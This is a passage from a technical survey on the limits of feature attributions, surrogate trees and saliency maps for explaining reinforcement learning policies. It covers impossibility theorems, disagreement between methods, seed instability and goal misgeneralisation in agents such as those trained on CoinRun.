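Qian and colleagues cut the printed trees to three levels of tests, which allows at most eight leaves, but they measured fidelity and return with the full trees. The scores therefore don't show how well a tree of readable size imitates the policy.

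To test whether people can use these surrogates, they ran a study with 50 participants on Ms. Pac-Man. Each participant received a decision tree and the feature values for four states, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The study recorded accuracy and response time, and participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Participants also compared clips of the original policy and the surrogate, and rated how much they trusted each.

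The questions do not seem to match the tree printed in the paper, which starts with a test on feature 13. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands. These fit the tree from the boundary-state version, which tests those three features at thresholds of 6,695, 2,305 and 14,173. That earlier work used the same study design with 30 participants trained in reinforcement learning. The larger study's results may therefore apply more to a tree fitted to 36 states than to ReShap's own surrogate.

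The study also tests only whether participants can follow the tree, which is narrower than understanding the policy. A participant needs no knowledge of the game to compare 15,112 with 14,173 and take the correct branch, so they could answer all four questions correctly and still be unable to predict what the agent will do when a ghost approaches. A more demanding test would show participants a new game screen and ask them to predict the original policy's next move, with and without the tree.

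## Correlated features, conflicting methods and impossibility proofs

People often use attributions to predict what a policy would do if a feature changed, but these predictions can be wrong. Even for a model with a single input, raising a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and changing a feature with an attribution of zero may change the output.

### One input

The function f(x) = x(2 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then falls back to 0 at x = 2. With only one feature, completeness alone requires the attribution to equal f(x) minus the output at the baseline, so SHAP and integrated gradients agree. The table uses a baseline of 0.

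| x | Attribution | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |

At x = 1.5 the attribution is positive, but raising x lowers the output. At x = 2 the attribution is zero, although the output changes faster there than at the other two points. The attributions are correct as comparisons with the baseline, since f(2) equals f(0), but they do not determine the slope.

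The same can happen with a steering policy. Suppose two vehicles are each p = 1 metre from the middle of the lane and not moving sideways. One sets its steering command u to −2p, and the other sets it to −6p + 4p². Against a baseline of p = 0, both policies have an attribution of −2 for position. If the vehicles drift out to 1.2 metres, the first vehicle's command strengthens to −2.4, while the second's weakens to −1.44.

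### What the theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects every attribution method with two properties:

- Complete: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. (Shapley's linearity axiom is a different condition.)

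Integrated gradients and SHAP with independent replacement have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline sometimes puts the feature outside the neighbourhood of interest, which runs from x − δ to x + δ. Its second assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces of any slope outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

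Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases within the neighbourhood, and decides by looking only at the attributions. Specificity is the probability that the user accepts "rises" when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the output actually falls. Both are worst cases over all the models in the class. The theorem states that

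specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Ignoring the model and flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this bound. Always rejecting "rises" gives 0 and 1, which also reaches it. No rule based on the attributions can guarantee more than these guesses. The same bound holds for any other pair of local behaviours, such as responding to the feature and ignoring it.

Bilodeau and colleagues begin their proof by choosing any model behaviour near an input x and any number φ. They keep the model fixed in that neighbourhood and adjust it elsewhere until its average over the baseline is φ below its output at x. By completeness, the feature's attribution is then φ. They can do this for a model that rises near x and for one that falls there, so both models have the same attribution.

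Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity, and their theorem limits what a user can infer from attributions with these properties. Some later papers misreport this result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

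Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study the average case. Their models include ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average between 0.5 and 1, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs for at least 28% of these models.

### Experiments on eight datasets

The theorem does not establish whether ordinary training produces such models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess endings, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). They took 20 test examples from each dataset and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They measured directly whether raising or lowering the feature gives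 the higher output, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to infer both answers from the attributions, using 40 different thresholds.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method performed close to chance.

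The image result is less damaging than it seems because the features were single pixels, ten for each test. A single pixel usually has little effect on an image classifier, and few people would ask what effect it has. The tabular results are more relevant to policies with a few named inputs, such as those for cart-pole, but none of the eight datasets involved a policy.

### When an attribution is informative

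In a linear model, each attribution is the weight times the feature's distance from the baseline, so dividing by that distance recovers the weight, which gives the model's exact response to any change in that feature. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that, under weak assumptions, a user learns nothing new about a model from common explanations, but the explanations become informative if the user already knows that the model is simple or robust.

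The one-input case shows how such knowledge helps. At x = 1.5, the attribution of 0.75 means that the slope averages 0.5 between 0 and 1.5. If the slope never changes by more than K per unit of x, the slope at 1.5 differs from that average by at most 1.5K/2. With K = 0.4, it must lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so the output rises as x increases. With K = 2, the actual value for x(2 − x), it could be anywhere from −1 to 2. Limiting only how steep the model can be is generally not enough, because Bilodeau and colleagues' proof also works with models of limited steepness.

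K is usually unknown for a policy network. A gradient avoids the problem when the change is small enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it then reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods can still fail. But the change may have to be very small. The lane-keeping policy that steers harder beyond 1 metre has a local weight of −1 at 0.99 metres, which is correct for only the next centimetre.

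For larger changes, one can query the policy directly. Suppose we want to know whether a command responds when a feature rises by up to δ. Any response that matters reaches a size of ε somewhere in that range, and the command never changes by more than L per unit. A response that peaks at ε then stays above zero over a stretch of at least 2ε/L. A query at a random point hits that stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ) or more, so n queries find the response with a probability of at least

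1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With δ = 1, ε = 0.2 and L = 2, 20 queries find it 99% of the time. If the peak is at the end of the range, the stretch is half as long and the figure drops to 88%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% change in output with over 90% sensitivity. That is practical for most policy networks, but the result covers only one question about one state.

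### Why methods disagree

Many people run several attribution methods and hope that they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They worried most when methods gave different top features, opposite signs for the same feature or different feature orderings. All but one said that attribution values cannot be compared between methods.

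Krishna and colleagues defined measures of how much two explanations agree. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that the explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those with the same rank in both. If one method ranks a cart-pole policy's inputs as pole angle, angular velocity, cart position, and another ranks them as pole angle, cart position, cart velocity, their feature agreement for k = 3 is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 1/3.

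Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed, across all types of model. Sarpong and Commey summarise the results as a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. In a separate study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

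Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods, including LIME, kernel SHAP, occlusion, gradients and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function. The methods disagree only because they approximate it in different neighbourhoods and measure the error differently. No method can be best in every neighbourhood, so Han and colleagues recommend choosing the one that best approximates the model in the neighbourhood that matters to the user.

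The one-input function shows why. At x = 1.5 the gradient is −1, while integrated gradients gives 0.75, an average slope of 0.5. For each slope, the table lists the outputs that a straight line through the point would predict at other inputs.

| New x | True output | Prediction with slope −1 | Prediction with slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |

The gradient is much more accurate for a small change, and the average slope is exact for a return to the baseline. The two explanations have opposite signs because they describe different changes, so voting between them would make no sense.

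### Faithfulness tests also disagree

Testing the explanations for faithfulness does not remove the need to choose. Besides sufficiency and comprehensiveness, Shanklin and colleagues examine infidelity, which measures how badly an attribution predicts the change in output when the input changes. If φ lists the attributions and I is a random change, infidelity is the average of

(φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

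Infidelity can provably rank two explanations in the opposite order from either of the other tests. Its own ranking can also reverse when the random changes come from a different distribution. In the one-input example, the slope of −1 scores better if the changes are all about 0.1 in size, but the slope of 0.5 scores better if they all return x to 0.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" leaves open which inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. These choices must depend on what the explanation is for. If an engineer wants to know what a vehicle does when a lane marker is a few centimetres out of place, the comparisons should move the marker by that distance rather than delete it.

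Attributions can also be better at showing how much a feature matters than at showing the direction of its effect. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, an old language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features and computed each feature's average SHAP value. They then raised 116 features one at a time and measured the change in the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

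The sizes of the SHAP values correlated with the sizes of the measured effects at 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the classifier. For the signed values, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at between 0.42 and 0.80, far more strongly than any of them did with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

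The failure on direction may come largely from averaging. For a linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its mean over the test sentences and its mean over 100 baseline sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly noise and its sign is close to arbitrary. SHAP values for single sentences did better on direction, though their average correlation with the effects was only 0.09 to 0.14 among active features. The classifiers and the language model may also use the features differently, so a SHAP value could describe the classifier correctly and still fail this test.

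### Rankings that change with the random seed

All of these conflicts concern a single trained model. Retraining adds another, because two models trained on the same data can rely on different features. Caraker and colleagues prove that, when features are collinear (strongly correlated with each other), no ranking of the features can be all of the following:

- Faithful: it ranks feature j above feature k whenever the model's attributions do.
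- Stable: it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up.)

The four-line proof considers two collinear features, j and k. Some training runs produce a model that relies more on j, and others produce a model that relies more on k. A complete ranking has to rank one feature above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is also stable, it ranks j above k for every model, including those that rely more on k, so it is not faithful to those models.

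The theorem holds for any attribution method that gives such opposite orders. It does not imply that the attributions are wrong, since faithful explanations of two models should differ if the models rely on different features. But it would be a mistake to present one model's ranking as a fact about the data or the task.

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. The models were gradient-boosted trees, which sum the outputs of many small decision trees, and each feature's importance was its average absolute SHAP value. A dataset counted as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest, partly because a dataset with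 more features has more pairs that could change order.

Correlation alone does not make the order of two features unstable. In a dataset of breast tumours, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order 48% of the time. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 changed order only 2% of the time, because one feature was clearly more important.

On the tumour data, 87% of all feature pairs changed order in more than 10% of cases for neural networks, compared with 37% for trees. Kernel SHAP has sampling noise similar to LIME's, but this explains little of the instability. When Caraker and colleagues recomputed the values for one fixed network, only 11% of pairs were unstable. However, each retrained model also had its own split into training and test data. Fixing the split lowered the figure for trees from 37% to 23%, so the 87% for networks probably also overstates the effect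 of retraining alone.

Their remedy, called DASH, is to average the importance scores over many retrained models and report a tie when the averages are too close to separate. This gives up completeness in exchange for stability. The number of models needed to keep the error rate for a pair at 5% is about 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the average difference between the two features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For the two measures of tumour size, this comes to about 120 models. With 25 models, the pair still changed order 30% of the time. (The paper reports no changes with 50, but the study had only 50 models, so there was probably only one average to compute.)

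### Retrained policies

Caraker and colleagues' theorem concerns supervised models, which learn from a fixed dataset. Gross, Betten and Spieker come closer to policies in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025). They computed an optimal policy for a formal model of an environment and trained several networks to imitate it, each with a different seed. For each network, they then calculated every state it could reach and the probability of each transition. This shows whether two networks behave identically even when the environment is random, which a few test episodes cannot show.

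Some of the networks behaved identically in that environment but had different feature rankings by gradient size. The gradients may overstate the difference, because two networks can choose the same action in every state while giving it different scores.

The proof also applies to reinforcement learning, since it requires only two training runs that rank a pair of features in opposite orders. In the lane-marker example, the random initial weights determine whether the policy relies more on the position p or the marker m. If both initial weights come from the same distribution, p has the larger weight in half of the runs, and two runs rank the features in opposite orders half of the time. Conditional Shapley values avoid this only by giving p and m equal credit in every run.

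The 68% figure describes boosted trees on tabular data and does not apply to policies, whose rankings are probably less stable because a retrained policy collects its own data. It may learn a different gait or route, visit different states and end up with a different baseline. Any of these can change the attributions even if the policy uses redundant features in the same way as before. To separate the causes, one can compute attributions for every retrained policy on the same recorded states with the same baseline, and check how often the policies choose the same action in those states.

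Averaging attributions over seeds also describes the training procedure rather than any particular policy. In the lane-marker example, the average attributions for p and m at p = m = 1 approach −1 each, which correctly shows that the training procedure favours neither. Policy B, which uses both readings equally, has those same attributions, but the vehicle on the road may be running policy C, which steers by the marker alone. An engineer checking that vehicle therefore needs an explanation of its own policy.

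## Explanations in environments the policy has not seen

An engineer usually computes an explanation from states recorded in one environment and then relies on it in another. In the new environment, the policy may stop working or competently pursue the wrong goal, or the explanation may no longer describe the policy.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the two failures in a single agent. The agent earns rewards by visiting coloured spheres in an order it has to discover. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, even though its observations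 included the penalties. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent did worse when it could still navigate well than when it got stuck.

The skilled failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The term describes only behaviour. A policy has a goal in this sense if it performs a task well in some environment, whether or not the network represents that task internally.

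An explanation and the policy it explains can fail independently. A surrogate may stop matching a policy that still works perfectly. The policy may also fail, for example by steering a car off the road, while an attribution of its output remains exact.

### Moving the marker

In the lane-marker example, policies A, B and C give the same command whenever the marker reading m equals the position p. Suppose the vehicle is at p = 1 with v = 0.5, but the marker reading is m = −1. The table shows the new commands and two kinds of Shapley attribution.

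| Policy | Old command | New command | Independent replacement (p, v, m) | Conditioning on the new environment (p, v, m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: −2p − v | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2, −0.5, 0 | −1, −0.5, −1 |
| B: −p − v − m | −2.5 | −0.5 | −1, −0.5, +1 | 0, −0.5, 0 |
| C: −v − 2m | −2.5 | +1.5 | 0, −0.5, +2 | +1, −0.5, +1 |

Policy A still steers towards the middle of the lane, while policy C steers away from it. An engineer who knew C's weights could have predicted this, because the marker reading falls by 2 and its weight is −2, so the command rises by 4, from −2.5 to +1.5. Conditional attributions from the training environment would not have helped, because they give −1 to m under all three policies. An engineer who treated that −1 as a weight would predict a command of −0.5 for every vehicle, which is right only for B.

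The last column applies when m = −p in every state of the new environment, as if the camera image were mirrored. Given either reading alone, the average command under policy C is then +2, so p and m get +1 each, compared with −1 each in the training environment. C's weights are the same in both environments, and only the relation between the two readings has changed.

If the engineer explains the new state but still averages over training states, C's attributions change again, to −1 for p, −0.5 for v and +3 for m. A conditional attribution therefore means little unless the engineer also states which environment supplied the baseline.

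This one state also can't show how the policy is failing. Suppose the command sets the vehicle's sideways acceleration. If someone has repainted the marker 2 metres to the side, then m = p − 2 everywhere, and policy C drives smoothly to the new marker and stays there, which is goal misgeneralisation. If the camera image is mirrored, C accelerates away from the middle and leaves the road. At p = 1 and v = 0.5, the readings, the command and the independent-replacement attributions against the training baseline are identical in both cases, so only the states that follow distinguish the two failures.

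### How far a surrogate's fidelity carries over

For a surrogate that imitates a policy's choice of action, there is a simple limit on how much worse it can get. Let P(s) be the share of time the policy spends in state s in the old environment and P′(s) the share in the new one. Let e(s) be 1 if the surrogate and the policy choose different actions in s, and 0 if they agree. The old rate of disagreement is ε = Σ P(s)e(s), and the new rate is

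ε′ = Σ P′(s)e(s) = ε + Σ [P′(s) − P(s)] e(s).

The last sum is largest when the surrogate is wrong in exactly those states that have become more common. It then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions,

d = ½ Σ |P′(s) − P(s)|,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no states in common. Therefore ε′ ≤ ε + d.

If d = 0.4, a surrogate that disagrees with the policy in 5% of the old states can disagree in up to 5% + 40% = 45% of the new ones. Suppose the policy spends 40% of its time in entirely new states and divides the rest among the old states in the same proportions as before. The surrogate then disagrees at most 0.6 × 5% + 40% = 43% of the time. Disagreement can reach 45% only if the surrogate agreed with the policy in every state that became rarer. With no shared states, d = 1 and the limit is 105%, which is uninformative because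 disagreement can never exceed 100%.

The same argument works for continuous commands. If the surrogate's error never exceeds M, its average error rises by at most M × d. In both cases, the distributions describe the policy's own path, not the path the surrogate would take if it were in control.

The bound is a worst case, and it depends heavily on how states are described. Recolouring one object in a video game changes every frame that contains it, so d can be 1 even though the game plays exactly as before and a surrogate that never tests colour loses no fidelity. In the lane-marker example, the original and mirrored cameras share only the states with p = m = 0, so d is practically 1. Policy A's formula is a surrogate for policy C with perfect fidelity in training, but with the mirrored camera it gives the wrong command everywhere except at p = 0. C's own formula keeps perfect fidelity.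 Both surrogates have the same score on the training log, and the bound does not distinguish them either.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a version of the lane-marker problem in a trained network. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. The researchers trained agents with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin next to a wall at the far right, and then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

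The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Because an agent that ignores the coin sometimes bumps into it by chance, the researchers also worked out how often agents would miss the coin if it were invisible. The trained agents missed it slightly less often than that, so the coin may have had a small influence on them.

Langosco and colleagues ran two further tests to see what the agents had learned instead. PPO trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the state value. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic valued the wall, giving its highest estimates just before it, but the actor simply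 kept moving the agent right, through the wall, in all 114 cases where the agent reached it.

Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. That choice would have been hard to predict from a saliency map made in training, because the yellow line's colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

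### What an attribution in training could have revealed

Langosco and colleagues computed gradient maps of the critic's value estimate for CoinRun frames. In both training and test levels, the maps gave large attributions to the end wall and occasionally to the coin, the enemies and the buzzsaws. The training maps alone were grounds for suspicion, since the wall is worth nothing in the game. But the researchers concluded from the maps only that the wall appears more important than the coin, which might still matter somewhat. They also found the signs of the attributions hard to interpret, because buzzsaws, which kill the agent, sometimes seemed to raise the value. Only the comparison of frames with and without the coin showed how little the coin mattered.

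Those maps also explain the output of the critic, which doesn't choose the actions. A reader might have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, but it didn't stop when the wall was permeable.

Maps of the actor's output have a different weakness, which is that they omit any tendency that stays the same in every state. If a policy presses right with the same probability in every state, its output on any frame equals its output on the baseline. By completeness, the attributions then sum to zero, and methods that give no attribution to unused features assign zero to every pixel. A real CoinRun policy also has to jump, so its maps would show obstacles, but not its constant tendency to go right. The only warning would be that the coin receives no attribution, and a viewer could easily explain that away, since an agent avoiding a buzzsaw has no immediate use for the coin.

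More varied training did correct the goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the tests. The same amount of variation improves conditional attributions much less. Suppose the lane marker is in a random place in 2% of training states, so that its reading is unrelated to the position there. Policy A now earns more reward than policy C, because C steers wrongly in those states. At p = m = 1, the average marker reading given the position is 0.98 instead of 1. The conditional attributions of p and m are then −1.02 and −0.98 for policy A, and −0.98 and −1.02 for policy C. These are still almost the same, even though A has learned to ignore the marker and C steers by it alone.

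### Readable features and varied levels

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already studied a CoinRun agent with attributions. They trained it for about two billion time steps, after which it failed about 1 in 200 levels. They used integrated gradients to attribute the critic's estimate to the units of a middle layer rather than to pixels, and then grouped the units into a few features. Many of these features matched objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies, and their attributions usually had the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies.

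Hilton and colleagues checked the features by editing the network's weights to make the agent blind to one of them. Removing the buzzsaw feature raised the share of levels that ended at a buzzsaw from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure stayed about the same. The feature found by attribution therefore does help the agent avoid buzzsaws, but making the buzzsaws invisible raised the share to 32.20%, so the network must also detect them in other ways.

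They suspected that features become readable only if the training levels are varied enough, because a network that can memorise its levels doesn't have to recognise objects. To test this, they varied the number of training levels, using seven different values and training two agents at each. Two researchers then judged what share of each agent's features made sense. The table shows the averages.

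| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so the training score did not show which had merely memorised those levels. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the features focused on irrelevant background objects, and the critic's value estimate rose smoothly, as if the network were tracking the number of steps left in the level.

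The ratings are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven. Still, the trend suggests that unreadable attributions can be a sign that a policy will fail on new levels of the same kind.

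Readable attributions offer less reassurance about changes of a different kind. The levels varied in layout, but the coin was always at the end. The team that moved the coin also ran this published agent on its altered levels, and the agent ignored the coin there too, despite having a coin feature with positive attributions. (The two teams used slightly different versions of the game, so the coin's position was not the only change.)

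Hilton and colleagues explain why such credit is ambiguous. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the long wall beside it, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add 0 for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three fit the training levels. If the coin appears alone in the middle of a level, however, the estimate rises by 1 point in the first case, by 3 in the second, and not at all in the third.

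### Hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues provide the best-known example of saliency maps revealing that a policy relies on the wrong features. They trained agents to imitate an expert on three Atari games and added a row of hint pixels at the top of each frame. For some agents, the hints showed the expert's most probable action. Control agents saw random hints, so they had to learn from the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

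The maps differed clearly in all three games, and the agents that had useful hints attended to the hint pixels. To test whether non-experts would notice, the researchers showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
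| Agent with useful hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7% also named the hint pixels as the main information the hint-reading agent used. Without the maps, the same percentage had named the ball.

This is evidence that a map can reveal a dependence that behaviour hides. But the study was small and covered only one pair of agents. Every student also saw the videos in the same order, so some may have changed their answer because they could see the maps were meant to be informative. Even with the maps, about two in five students did not pick the control agent. The researchers did not report how the agents played without the hints, so the students' judgements of robustness cannot be checked against measured performance.

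The agent's reliance on the hint pixels was also unusually easy to detect. The pixels were separate from everything else on the screen, so blurring them left the ball and the paddle intact. They had no legitimate role in Breakout, so any saliency there was suspicious. By contrast, the CoinRun agent's habit of moving right does not correspond to any region of the screen, and a good agent might reasonably attend to a wall.

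### A sensible map and a hidden shortcut

An agent can learn a shortcut that looks legitimate in a saliency map. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained deep networks to play Pong. The saliency maps highlighted the player's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle, which are the game's three moving objects, so the agents seemed to play for the right reasons. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

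The game's programmers made the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay, so the two heights have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle the more reliable signal. Delfosse and colleagues discovered this through another kind of agent, which receives a list of objects and the distances between them and selects its moves with a decision tree. In one state, the tree's output depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. After the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agents, they could play with or without a visible opponent.

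The saliency maps correctly highlighted the opponent, but the same map fits both a policy that follows the ball and occasionally checks the opponent and a policy that fails without the opponent. The tree was more informative because it showed how the policy combined the objects. But it described the object-based agent, and only the test with the invisible opponent showed that the deep networks had the same weakness.

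*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a similar example from a small grid with lava, where the goal is always in the top right corner during training. Reading the tree showed that the policy could solve that one layout without having learned to look for the goal.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies check whether attributions predict failure under changed conditions. The most direct is by Beylier and colleagues, who compared four training algorithms on Breakout, with ten agents for each. By the end of training, agents trained with DQN and a variant called QR-DQN had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO, so this difference could not be inferred from the game score.

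The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Recolouring the score display and the wall above it, which changed a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent. The maps had therefore correctly shown which object mattered and which algorithms produced agents that depended on it.

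This is encouraging, but the evidence covers one kind of change in one game and a contrast between two groups of algorithms. DQN and QR-DQN also both store and reuse old experience, which might make agents fragile regardless of how much saliency falls on the bricks. A percentage of saliency also doesn't translate into an expected drop in reward, since 60% went with a nearly total loss but A2C and PPO, at 20%, lost hardly any. Beylier and colleagues leave predicting robustness and generalisation to future work.

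In another of their experiments, a simulated arm pressed coloured buttons. Saliency on the buttons was lower for agents trained with fixed buttons than for agents trained with buttons that moved by up to about 10 centimetres, which suggests that the fixed-button agents had memorised the positions. The paper compares only the two training conditions. It does not test the fixed-button agents on moved buttons, which would have shown whether the low saliency predicted failure.

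In the other recent example, Zhang and colleagues measure the share of a robot policy's saliency that falls on regions a person has marked as irrelevant. This measure would work for hint pixels but not for the opponent in Pong, which most people would have marked as relevant.

Most other work on changed conditions measures behaviour directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they had trained on. The agents' scores dropped sharply across several algorithms and network designs, while people coped well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) selects training situations in which the intended goal and its substitute require different actions, much as the randomly placed coins do, and finds that this makes goal misgeneralisation less likely.

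The largest of these studies, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines and tests each on more than 250 new environments. The aim is to predict their behaviour from how they were trained, without using attributions. These agents would allow a much stronger test of attributions than one game with recoloured bricks. One could compute attributions for each agent in its training environment and measure whether adding them improves on predictions made from training history alone.

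## How people over-read attributions and how to test a claim

People often report a saliency map, which is a set of numbers, as a statement about what the agent has in mind. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. If a map is bright around a tunnel, a viewer may conclude that the agent attends to the tunnel, understands what it is and aims at it, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

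| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The tunnel is salient | The method gave those pixels high scores | The map and its settings |
| The agent attends to the tunnel | The policy's output depends on that region | Changing the region affects the output more than changing others of the same size |
| The agent understands the tunnel | The policy responds to tunnels in general | The response follows the tunnel when it moves and stops when bricks fill it |
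| The agent acts because of the tunnel | The tunnel's position affects where the agent sends the ball | In continued play, the ball goes to the tunnel's new position |

A policy can meet one of these standards but fail the next. In CoinRun, the critic assigned high value to the end wall, but the actor ran through the wall when it was able to.

People misread numerical attributions in similar ways. Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of claim in applied papers that attributions do not support without strong extra assumptions: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. The first is defensible only if "feature" means the number the network receives, not what that number measures in the world. The second is wrong even for the one-line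 cart-pole policy, where a lean of 0.10 radians receives +1.0 but one more radian would raise the score by 10.

### Forty-six claims about Atari agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers use saliency maps for agents. From a set of 90 papers, they collected 46 claims about Atari agents, which came from 11 of the papers. All 46 treat the salient areas as what the agent focuses on. Forty of them (87%) go on to propose an explanation of what the agent has learned or why it acts as it does. Only three (7%) come with a further experiment. (The list leaves out the fish that Mott and colleagues added to Seaquest, so the last figure may be slightly low.)

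Some claims are hard to test as worded. One paper says a racing agent "celebrates in advance", citing a map that shifts from the cars to the mileage board near the end of a stage. Another says a diver in Seaquest is "misunderstood as an enemy". Atrey and colleagues call the second claim unfalsifiable, but a more precise version would be testable. If the agent treats divers as enemies, it should fire at a diver about as often as at an enemy in the same place.

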